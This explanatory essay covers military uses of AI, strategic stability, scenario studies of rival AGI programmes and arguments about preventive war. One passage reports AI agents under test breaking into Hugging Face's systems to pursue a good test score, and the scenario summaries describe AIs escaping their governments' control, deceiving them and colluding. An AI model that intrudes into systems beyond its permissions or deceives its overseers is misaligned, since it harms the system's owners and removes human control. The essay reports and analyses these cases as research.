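# Military uses of advanced AI and the conflicts they could cause between rival states

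## Where militaries use AI and what makes a rivalry unstable

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for armed forces that people used to think needed human intelligence, such as recognising a missile launcher in a photograph or steering an aircraft without a pilot. What counts as AI changes over time. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, scholars expected a computer able to win at chess to be a "smart" machine, but called it ordinary programming once it existed. The United States, China and Russia all pursue military AI, and analysts disagree about whether it makes war between such rivals more likely. They disagree partly because the term covers software that advises people, weapons that act on their own, and general models that speed up research and production.

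Military automation predates current AI. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that, by most accounts, would try to reach the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Historians still dispute how it worked and whether it ever fully entered service. Perimeter did not use machine learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a program derives its behaviour from patterns in example data. Such a program's performance depends on the quality of its examples, and for some military events hardly any exist. Software meant to recognise a nuclear attack, for instance, would have to learn from simulations.

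### Advisers, weapons and general models

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions to people who decide. For example, it might search hours of drone video and mark possible missile launchers for an officer to judge. The officer can catch a mistake only by looking for one, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. The article on strategic stability links this bias to the age of a technology. Users overrate a system early on, but may later distrust it even after it has become reliable. The harm from too much trust depends on how a system is used, and could be severe with a missile-warning program.

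Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition excludes a drone that a pilot steers by radio but includes some shipboard guns that have been in use for decades. Crews switch these guns to automatic because incoming missiles arrive too fast for a gunner to respond. People still choose when and where to activate such a weapon, but after that it can attack the wrong target without anyone having approved the attack.

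General models, such as the large language models that write text and computer code, affect a war less directly. They can help engineers design a drone or run the experiments behind the next AI model, so they affect an army's future equipment more than its current operations. Advanced AI means AI at or beyond the level of today's most capable general models, including the hypothetical systems that many forecasts assume. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for it. Because these kinds of AI differ, any single study has limited application. The article on strategic stability, for instance, covers only algorithms built for a specific task, so its conclusions do not carry over to a world in which one state has AGI and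 its rival does not.

The newest figures on general models date from November 2026. The best models already outdo people in mathematics and have formidable cybersecurity skills, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and the companies that make them use them to build their successors. Four researchers from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They found that its models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and credited AI with most of the acceleration, according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers thought most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment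 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI published more data and reported a smaller effect. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finish alone at 46%, up from 23% in March, but on a measure close to METR's the company found only a small rise in its rate of progress. Forecasts differ just as widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The previous December, their group, the AI Futures Project, had forecast superintelligence for 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,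 objects that such forecasts rest on tidy test problems, and that the work AI completes inside OpenAI and Google falls further behind them every month. A government that wants to know whether a rival is about to pull ahead has no better evidence than this.

### Six domains

A deployment domain is the setting in which a military uses AI. In nuclear forces, the obvious use is early warning, where a program could learn to recognise the signature of a missile launch. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures that leaders use to detect attacks and order the use of nuclear weapons. Under the sea, the task is to find submarines. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to collect ocean data and train software by trial and error to track targets better than people do. In space, software can follow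 the orbits of thousands of satellites and alert an operator when one starts to approach another.

In cyberspace, AI models can search computer code for flaws, which is equally useful to attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to repair them. A drone with image recognition can stay on course to its target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. In intelligence, targeting and command, software can combine satellite images, drone video and other sources fast enough to follow a vehicle in near real time.

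The domains overlap. If the vehicle in the last example is a truck carrying a nuclear missile, an intelligence tool becomes a threat to a nuclear force, regardless of why its owner bought it. Some domains are also easier to observe than others. Armies have used AI-guided drones and targeting software in wars, but the use of AI in nuclear forces is still at too early a stage to assess empirically, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

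### What holds a rivalry steady

Most of the vocabulary for judging these uses comes from the Cold War. Deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. It works only if the rival believes the threat, just as a burglar alarm deters only burglars who think it is connected. Between nuclear powers, that belief rests on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Britain has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times since 1969, so an enemy who destroyed every British base would still face retaliation.

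A crisis has first-strike stability when neither side would gain by attacking first. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the lack of it with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he suspects the other is about to. First-strike stability removes this pressure to start a war that neither side wants, though it does not rule out war altogether.

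A state that fears a rival may attack it pre-emptively or preventively. It attacks pre-emptively when it believes the rival is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians disagree about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Writers on AI often blur the two, and the article on strategic stability uses both words for what a stable balance should discourage. But they call for different remedies. Missiles that an enemy cannot find make pre-emption pointless, but they do much less to reassure a state that fears how strong its rival will be in five years.

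Many preventive attacks stem from a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against a rival, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. A pledge of restraint from Athens would not have settled that fear, because Athens could have broken it once it was stronger. Researchers use mathematical models of bargaining to work out when this problem leads to war.

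The offence-defence balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Leaders act on what they believe the balance to be, and they may be wrong. In 1914 Germany expected its Schlieffen Plan to defeat France quickly and free the army to turn on Russia, but the war lasted four years and killed about ten million people. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists that plan with Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022, and warns that AI could convince another government that it can win easily. The warning is sound, but these examples are all wars that broke out, so they don't show how often leaders were just as confident and held back.

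Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. The United States meant to escalate when it began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without authority from Moscow. For some hours, American leaders had to guess whether the Soviet leadership had chosen to escalate.

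### Five questions for every domain

A lead in AI in a domain rewards striking first only if the side that moves first does better than it would by waiting. Secret access to an enemy's computer network rewards striking first because the access is lost once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw. A better missile interception system mostly does not, unless its owner plans to strike first and then intercept the enemy's surviving missiles. The most dangerous case, and the one that concerns Brookings, is a belief that AI could disable an enemy's leadership and command systems before they can respond.

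AI can make a rivalry unstable if it threatens second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a state would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Drones that stay overhead for long periods, with software to combine what they see, could expose mobile launchers on land. Sensors placed in advance in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. The harm can begin as soon as a state stops trusting its weapons to survive, even if it has lost none of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* centrally argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to hand dangerous tasks to AI. If that is right, a state that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines gives the rival a reason to automate its own nuclear forces in riskier ways. The argument is deduced from the interests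 of states and has not yet been tested against the behaviour of any nuclear power.

Attribution means establishing who acted and whether they meant to, and AI makes intent in particular harder to judge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones cites the episode as an example of models putting a good test score above their designers' wishes. Had the agents belonged to an army and the network to a foreign defence ministry, the ministry would have had to decide whether the army had ordered the intrusion or it was an accident. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for dangerous encounters in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The article on strategic stability suggests a counterpart for autonomous systems, in which states would share information about their deployment, but this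 would help only if the victim believed the other state's explanation.

AI could lengthen or shorten the time available to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. AI that detected launches sooner could give an officer in his position more time to think. But AI could also reduce that time. Commanders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they can consult anyone may turn to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads have landed, or to pre-delegation, which gives subordinates the authority to fire in advance. Haste also strengthens automation bias, because it favours snap judgement over deliberation. Leaders, however, want to keep the decision in their own hands.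 In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. That wording leaves open how much of the information the human sees has already been processed by software.

A military advantage that needs only software can appear with little warning, which shortens the time in which a rival might consider a preventive attack. Building ten thousand drones takes motors, batteries, explosives and factories, and a rival can watch the factories grow, whereas ten thousand copies of a program need only the computers to run them. A software lead can also disappear quickly. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the finished model as well. Deploying software still takes longer than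 copying it, because large models need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and an armed force has to test a system before trusting lives to it. Doubt about whether anyone can fully validate AI in critical systems is already a main obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

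## Written scenarios of a world with rival AI programmes

No state has yet had AGI while its rival lacked it, so scenario writers have to imagine how the rival would react. They pick a few uncertainties, such as how many states will build AGI, and list several possible outcomes for each. They write a short story for each combination that seems important, then work out what a government could do to reach the good endings and avoid the bad ones. RAND, an American research organisation, now writes such stories about AI. Herman Kahn and his colleagues there used them to think about nuclear war in the 1950s, when RAND worked mainly for the US Air Force.

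*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) builds four scenarios by varying only who controls AI: lightly regulated American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations that surprise the world with a breakthrough, or an international consortium. In the second, the American government's takeover prompts other governments to start their own programmes for fear of falling behind. In the third, the Chinese breakthrough makes American leaders fear a military disadvantage. The scenarios go no further, because knowing who controls AI is not enough to determine how far apart the rivals are or how the loser responds.

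### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) used two variables and wrote eight scenarios. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Because they found little theory in the academic literature, they also drew on statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They then discussed draft scenarios in interviews with 26 people, including AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers, and revised the drafts in response.

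The work borrows from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan, ask which could fail, and choose signposts that would reveal a failure early. In one of the eight stories, for example, export controls might keep China short of advanced chips. A Chinese factory mass-producing them would be a signpost that this version of the story no longer holds. A discussion of assumptions follows each story, so readers can dispute them one at a time.

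The first variable is centralisation, meaning whether one actor leads in AGI or several race closely. Export controls on chips favour a single leader, as does the high cost of data centres, which few can pay. Copying makes a single leader less likely, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can release or a thief can take. The second variable is the effect on world power. It has four values because the interviewees disliked a plain choice between the United States winning and losing.

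| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Cold War 2 fits the grid awkwardly because it describes rough equality between the United States and China, yet counts as a gain for America's adversaries, since the United States loses an advantage it used to have. AGI stays so expensive that only the two largest powers can afford it. Both send autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines into a region where they already quarrel over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and both build AI tools for cyberattack. Neither slows down, because the other would gain. War would come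 from a miscalculation or an unintended encounter between machines. To reduce that risk, the scenario suggests more openness about AGI development and talks between unofficial experts. It attributes the added danger to the opacity of AI decisions, but does not show that an uncrewed ship's behaviour is harder to interpret than that of a crewed ship whose captain has secret orders.

In The New '90s the United States pulls far ahead. AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at repairing them, so the US government considers wide access too dangerous and takes direct control of development. Other countries build comparable systems more than a year later and put them to use years later. American research speeds up, and the economy and the armed forces benefit. There is no war, but only because the story assumes that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it.

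Mushroom Cloud Computing starts from much the same position but makes the opposite assumption. China sees the American lead growing, lacks the chips to catch up, and concludes that its decline will soon be permanent. It may then step up its efforts to control Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and threaten to use force. The paper compares this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 while under American economic sanctions. It calls a Chinese attack pre-emptive, but the attack would be preventive, since no American strike is imminent in the story. The paper also points out that Beijing's beliefs about AGI could start the war whatever AGI can do, and that China's nuclear weapons and trade ties might restrain it. Despite the title, the story contains no nuclear exchange and no AI in nuclear forces.

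These two stories differ on whether the trailing state can act, and dares to, before the leader's advantage is complete. The answer has to be an assumption in each story, because the two variables don't determine it.

The Corked Bottle shows how a rivalry might survive an agreement. An AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both sign it but cheat. Inspection is patchy, so each watches for indirect signs of the other's cheating, such as a burst of scientific discoveries or unusual economic growth, and an honest breakthrough could look like a violation. Both also explore military uses but struggle to test the systems well enough to trust them. The treaty keeps AGI away from terrorists and other private groups, but each government can still consider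 abandoning it and racing openly for military dominance.

Drones, other autonomous craft and cyberspace drive the conflict in Cold War 2, and cyberspace also shapes The New '90s. The quarrel in The Corked Bottle is about data centres and belongs to no military domain. None of the eight stories describes a conflict in space. None has a plot that depends on AI locating missile submarines or mobile launchers, so the stories are no guide to whether AI would threaten second-strike forces.

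### Equal rivals or a clear leader

RAND's stories place the danger of war in both a close race and a runaway lead, while a Canadian exercise placed it mainly in a close race. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister, brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa for the one-day exercise. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes three variables: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers lead the field and how far apart they are.

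The organisers set out five possible paths for AI progress to 2030, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Combining these with two levels of control and three arrangements of developers gives thirty combinations. The workshop discussed five of these, chosen to highlight risks that the organisers thought governments neglect. In AI Stall, systems barely improve and the main worry is misuse by criminals and terrorists. In Precarious Precipice, AI is advanced but short of AGI, and people gradually lose their place in decisions. In Rogue ASI, nobody can control a superintelligence that could end humanity.

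The remaining two scenarios differ only in how many superintelligences people control. The risk is "hyperwar", or fighting at a pace set by machines, in Hypercompetition, where there are two or more, and global tyranny in Hyperpower, where there is one. That contrast is plausible once the race is over. But to become the only one with superintelligence, a state would have to pass through a period of growing advantage, and Mushroom Cloud Computing sets its war in that period.

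The CIGI variables describe AI in general, so the hyperwar has no particular deployment domain. Domains appear mainly in the recommendations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say governments may need to limit AI in tasks such as launching nuclear missiles, and they call for arms control and limits on AI in key military decisions. They also suggest agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation. They take this idea from mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

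*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, tells a single story almost month by month until it splits into two endings. China steals an advanced model from a fictional American company, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on China's AI programme, which China has gathered into a protected site. The American lead is only a few months, and officials consider strikes on data centres and the fate of Taiwan. Neither ending includes a war between the two states. In one, the race continues, and AIs that no longer serve either government negotiate a sham peace before killing humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to make their AI trustworthy, and it makes a deal with a Chinese AI that betrays its own government.

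Cyber operations drive the conflict in the story, and nuclear forces matter mostly because officials fear that a lead in AI could neutralise them. The writers graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026 and found that measurable progress had been slower than predicted, while most of their qualitative predictions were holding up. Most scenarios are checked less than this. However, the grading covered only the development of AI. The main military and diplomatic events take place in 2027 or later, so the grading is not evidence for or against the story's account of how governments behave.

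### From AGI to national power

Many of these stories assume that AGI makes its owner stronger. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines that step. It takes as given a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and lists five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

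- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, or loss of control;
- downstream political effects.

None of them works automatically, because a state has to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this may sometimes be impossible.

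Some of the mechanisms would provoke a rival more than others. Economic growth is slow enough to give a rival time to adjust. Loss of control would threaten both states, which gives them a reason to talk. New military capabilities are the most likely to cause a crisis, but the framework treats them all as one mechanism, from a better drone to a way to find nuclear submarines.

CNAS divides the future into four phases and concludes that the race and the arrival of AGI could raise the risk of war or disaster in several ways. The commitment problem suggests how the risk might change between phases. While both states are pursuing AGI, neither has a finished system to attack, and they are likely to clash over chips and espionage. Once one state is about to achieve AGI, the other may see its last chance to prevent a lasting shift in power. If only one state has AGI, the other may still want to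 attack, but its opponent might by then be using AGI to defend itself. When both have it, a preventive attack makes less sense, and the danger is closer to the accidents of Cold War 2.

The passages that drew the most attention concern a United States that has fallen behind. It could try to sabotage China's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the study as saying that this "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to *Съветник на Обама*, on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, Stokes reasons that states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. His last and most dangerous option is to destroy data centres with conventional missiles and bombs, which would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed.

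Dir.bg objects that Stokes does not consider how China would probably respond to the bombing. This is a serious omission because China's response would determine whether a strike ended the crisis or started a war. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. CNAS partly concedes this point, noting that AGI may arrive gradually or out of sight, which would make the phases hard to tell apart. A government could believe that its rival was close to AGI when it was years away, and attack needlessly. The CNAS report's recommendations include better tracking of the inputs to AGI and a diplomatic channel with China. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

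### Whether China is racing

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. CNAS examines the country from four perspectives and finds a messy mixture of all of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide AI work in China the way it does in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, makes the strongest claim that China is pursuing AGI. He argues that the Party-state wants both breakthroughs in AGI and the spread of AI through the economy, and sees each as helping the other. Beijing and several provinces have had AGI initiatives since 2020, and the national AI+ plan of August 2025 ties AGI-linked targets to the country's modernisation. Such plans show what officials endorse, but they are weaker evidence of how much money and computing power goes to AGI in particular.

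In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. The journal American Affairs compares this view to treating AI like electricity and calls it perhaps the most influential in China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese companies as rushing to build world-class models but "playing a different game" from their American competitors.

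Some Chinese researchers want AGI but doubt that ever-larger language models will produce it. According to American Affairs, they expect it to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars. If they are right, an American agency that counts chips in data centres could miss the advance. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* cites an account of the 2024 session of the national legislature in which most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal, though some had called for a national effort the year before. The AI+ plan came about 17 months after that session, so part of the disagreement may reflect a change in policy.

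The stories of preventive war depend partly on whether Beijing thinks AGI would be decisive. If it does not, it has less reason to risk a war over Taiwan to stop an American lead. But American leaders who wrongly believed that China was racing to build AGI could sabotage what was mainly an industrial programme. American companies have encouraged that belief, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang also wrote the MAIM proposal with two others.

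Even a real race may not produce a lasting winner. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors would copy AGI, much as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. At that gap, one state might be alone in having AGI for only about three months, too short a time to turn the advantage into new weapons. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a three-month lead could grow instead of closing, roughly as happens in *AI 2027*.

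### How much weight a story can bear

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

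The New '90s shows how a scenario becomes less likely with each condition it requires. It requires AI to favour attackers, the United States to depend little on other countries, US controls to stop the technology from spreading, AGI not to undermine the state, and adversaries to be too weak to resist. If, purely for illustration, each condition had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The scenario also requires AI that people can control, which lowers the probability further.

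The choice of variables matters as much as the detail. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, so their futures may overstate the technical side and reflect the experts' blind spots. They set the balance between attack and defence, which could decide whether a crisis turns into a war, separately for individual stories instead of making it one of their two variables. Defence keeps pace in the future where a coalition of democracies leads, and attack has the advantage in The New '90s. A reader who compares the two endings may attribute the difference to centralisation when it comes partly from the assumed balance between attack and defence.

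RAND's eight futures also carry no probabilities. RAND chose them for their impact, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. This is reasonable, but a defence ministry with a limited budget still has to choose between preparing for an accident at sea and for an attack on Taiwan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models mostly drafted under human direction, recommends as a partial remedy that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook changes under a different investment or diplomatic strategy, because a bare probability does not tell a government whether its own actions would change the outcome.

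Defenders of scenarios reply that their aim is preparation rather than prediction. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside for a while how likely the scenarios are and consider "What if they occurred?" Pavel and colleagues quote Schelling's warning about "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They want governments to name in advance the events that should force a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. RAND has also turned scenarios into exercises in which participants must respond to a crisis as it unfolds, as Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*.

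RAND's own record gives this reply some support. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, yet one of the paper's four stories was about a Chinese surprise. In January 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did startle American investors. DeepSeek was not one of the three organisations in the story, and its model narrowed the American lead without ending it. Even so, a government that had planned for the story would have been better prepared than one that had relied on the experts.

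The reply is weaker when the preparation is itself a threat. Preparing for an earthquake does not make one more likely, but a rival can read a published plan to bomb its data centres as a statement of intent. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, read the CNAS report this way. It called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed how close the think tank is to the US government. A Chinese planner who agreed would have a reason to hide or harden data centres, which would make it even more difficult for the United States to tell how near China was to AGI.

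## Arguments from history and theory about how AI could lead to war

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this observation to sort explanations of war by what prevents the agreement. A government may hide or exaggerate its strength, it may face a commitment problem, or the two may quarrel over something they cannot divide. In its story of a Chinese move on Taiwan, RAND assumes that a commitment problem could lead to war, and historians can examine how often one has.

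*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Fearon's reasoning to a period of very rapid AI progress. Its author expects states could still divide most of what they dispute, though new issues might arise that allow no compromise. The author also worries that confused leaders, with no similar situation to learn from, could make big errors while acting in ways that look reasonable. Fearon's explanations don't cover this danger because he assumes that leaders calculate sensibly with the information they have.

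### Six pathways

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They examine six routes by which AI might contribute to a war. According to RAND's summary, they consider all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because the forces that restrained leaders in the past still operate. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further. Each of the six pathways can be checked against at least one historical case.

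AI could give a state such a large military or economic advantage that its leaders see an opportunity for aggression. The United States had such an advantage during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union, and the monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. However, the American stockpile was small at first and the public was tired of war, so a state with a larger lead and less reluctance to fight might attack.

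A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage may consider a preventive war. In the early 1960s American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and they sounded out Moscow about joint action. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its bomb the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little. The Americans held back largely because they thought they could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, but a government that expected AGI to be decisive might not think it could tolerate a rival having it.

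Machines could also make leaders more willing to attack by reducing the casualties and material losses they expect from war. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, which made the campaign easier to sustain at home. But Yugoslavia, unlike a nuclear power, could not strike back at NATO's cities. Uncrewed systems can also help leaders avoid escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected Iranian deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

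If AI causes mass unemployment or unrest, leaders might start a foreign quarrel to deflect anger from themselves. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, days after large protests. Historians dispute how much the protests mattered, since planning for the invasion had begun before them. Some evidence also goes against the general claim. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that Chinese leaders facing internal threats often compromised in territorial disputes because they needed their neighbours' cooperation.

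An AI system might take military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control. People have made comparable mistakes without starting a war. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, among them a member of the US Congress. President Reagan denounced the Soviet Union but did not respond with force. AI accidents could be harder to contain because thousands of copies of a program can share a flaw and make the same mistake within minutes, which the victim might take for a coordinated attack.

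Finally, decision-support systems could give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice. The Soviet Union had a primitive version of this problem in the early 1980s, when the KGB used a computer model to estimate how far the country was falling behind the United States. KGB officers abroad also had orders to report signs of a coming nuclear attack, and some sent alarming reports they did not believe. The effort reinforced the fears of the leaders who had ordered it. It did not lead to war, though historians still argue about how close the two sides came in 1983.

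In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. According to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), a source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsday scenarios to notice a real one. The episode is evidence that a chatbot's mistake can affect military planning. It is weaker evidence that such a mistake could start a war, because intercepting a ship is several steps short of war and the claim that it came close rests on a source's judgement.

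Of the six pathways, preventive war and distorted advice are the hardest to dismiss, because the usual restraints protect least against them. Nuclear deterrence discourages a leader tempted by an easy conquest, but it may not reassure one who thinks a rival is about to make deterrence useless. Human oversight can stop a machine from firing by mistake, but it helps less when the overseer relies on the same machine for information about events. Both pathways can lead to war even if AI has given nobody a real advantage.

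AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also offers the "good news" that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. The Bulletin seems more worried than the article it published. In 2026 it moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and AI Frontiers links the move to fear of AI in nuclear decisions. But the clock's setting is a poor measure of risk. It stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the superpowers came far closer to nuclear war than they are known to have come since.

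### When a state might attack to stop AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI, if it would radically alter the balance of power, could tempt states to fight preventive wars, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They set out variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply them to AGI development. Older research on preventive war emphasises four considerations, and each works differently for AGI than it did for nuclear weapons.

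The motive for war grows with the size and speed of the expected shift in power. Forecasts of AGI often assume a huge, sudden shift, which would make the motive unusually strong. If a state still needs years to build factories, produce weapons and train units after it gets a better model, the shift is slower and its rival has time to respond.

An attack on a rival's AI programme might also fail. Israel had to hit only one site in Iraq in 1981, yet the raid pushed Saddam Hussein towards a larger and more secret nuclear programme. An AI programme is spread over many data centres, and its most important results are files and knowledge that can survive if the buildings are destroyed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects the MAIM proposal partly because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the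 other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might still delay the rival's programme, which could be enough for a government that believed it was only months behind.

The attacker must weigh that delay against the cost of the war that might follow, and decide when to strike. Unlike AGI development, a nuclear programme passes visible milestones, such as the production of weapons-grade material and a first test. The RAND essay expresses doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A government that waited for certainty might therefore never attack.

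The state's decision also depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. It may be able to catch up, steal the model or negotiate a share of the benefits. American officials could tolerate China's nuclear bomb in 1964 because they expected to be able to deter China from using it. A state that thinks it can steal a rival's AGI within months has a similar reason to wait. The danger is greatest when a government sees no tolerable future alongside a rival with AGI.

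These considerations make an attack unattractive unless a leader holds several beliefs at once: that AGI is near, that it will be decisive, that an attack would delay it for long enough, and that nothing short of war would help. A leader could act on these beliefs even if they were false. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its actual state. Fear of a disarming first strike with AGI could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

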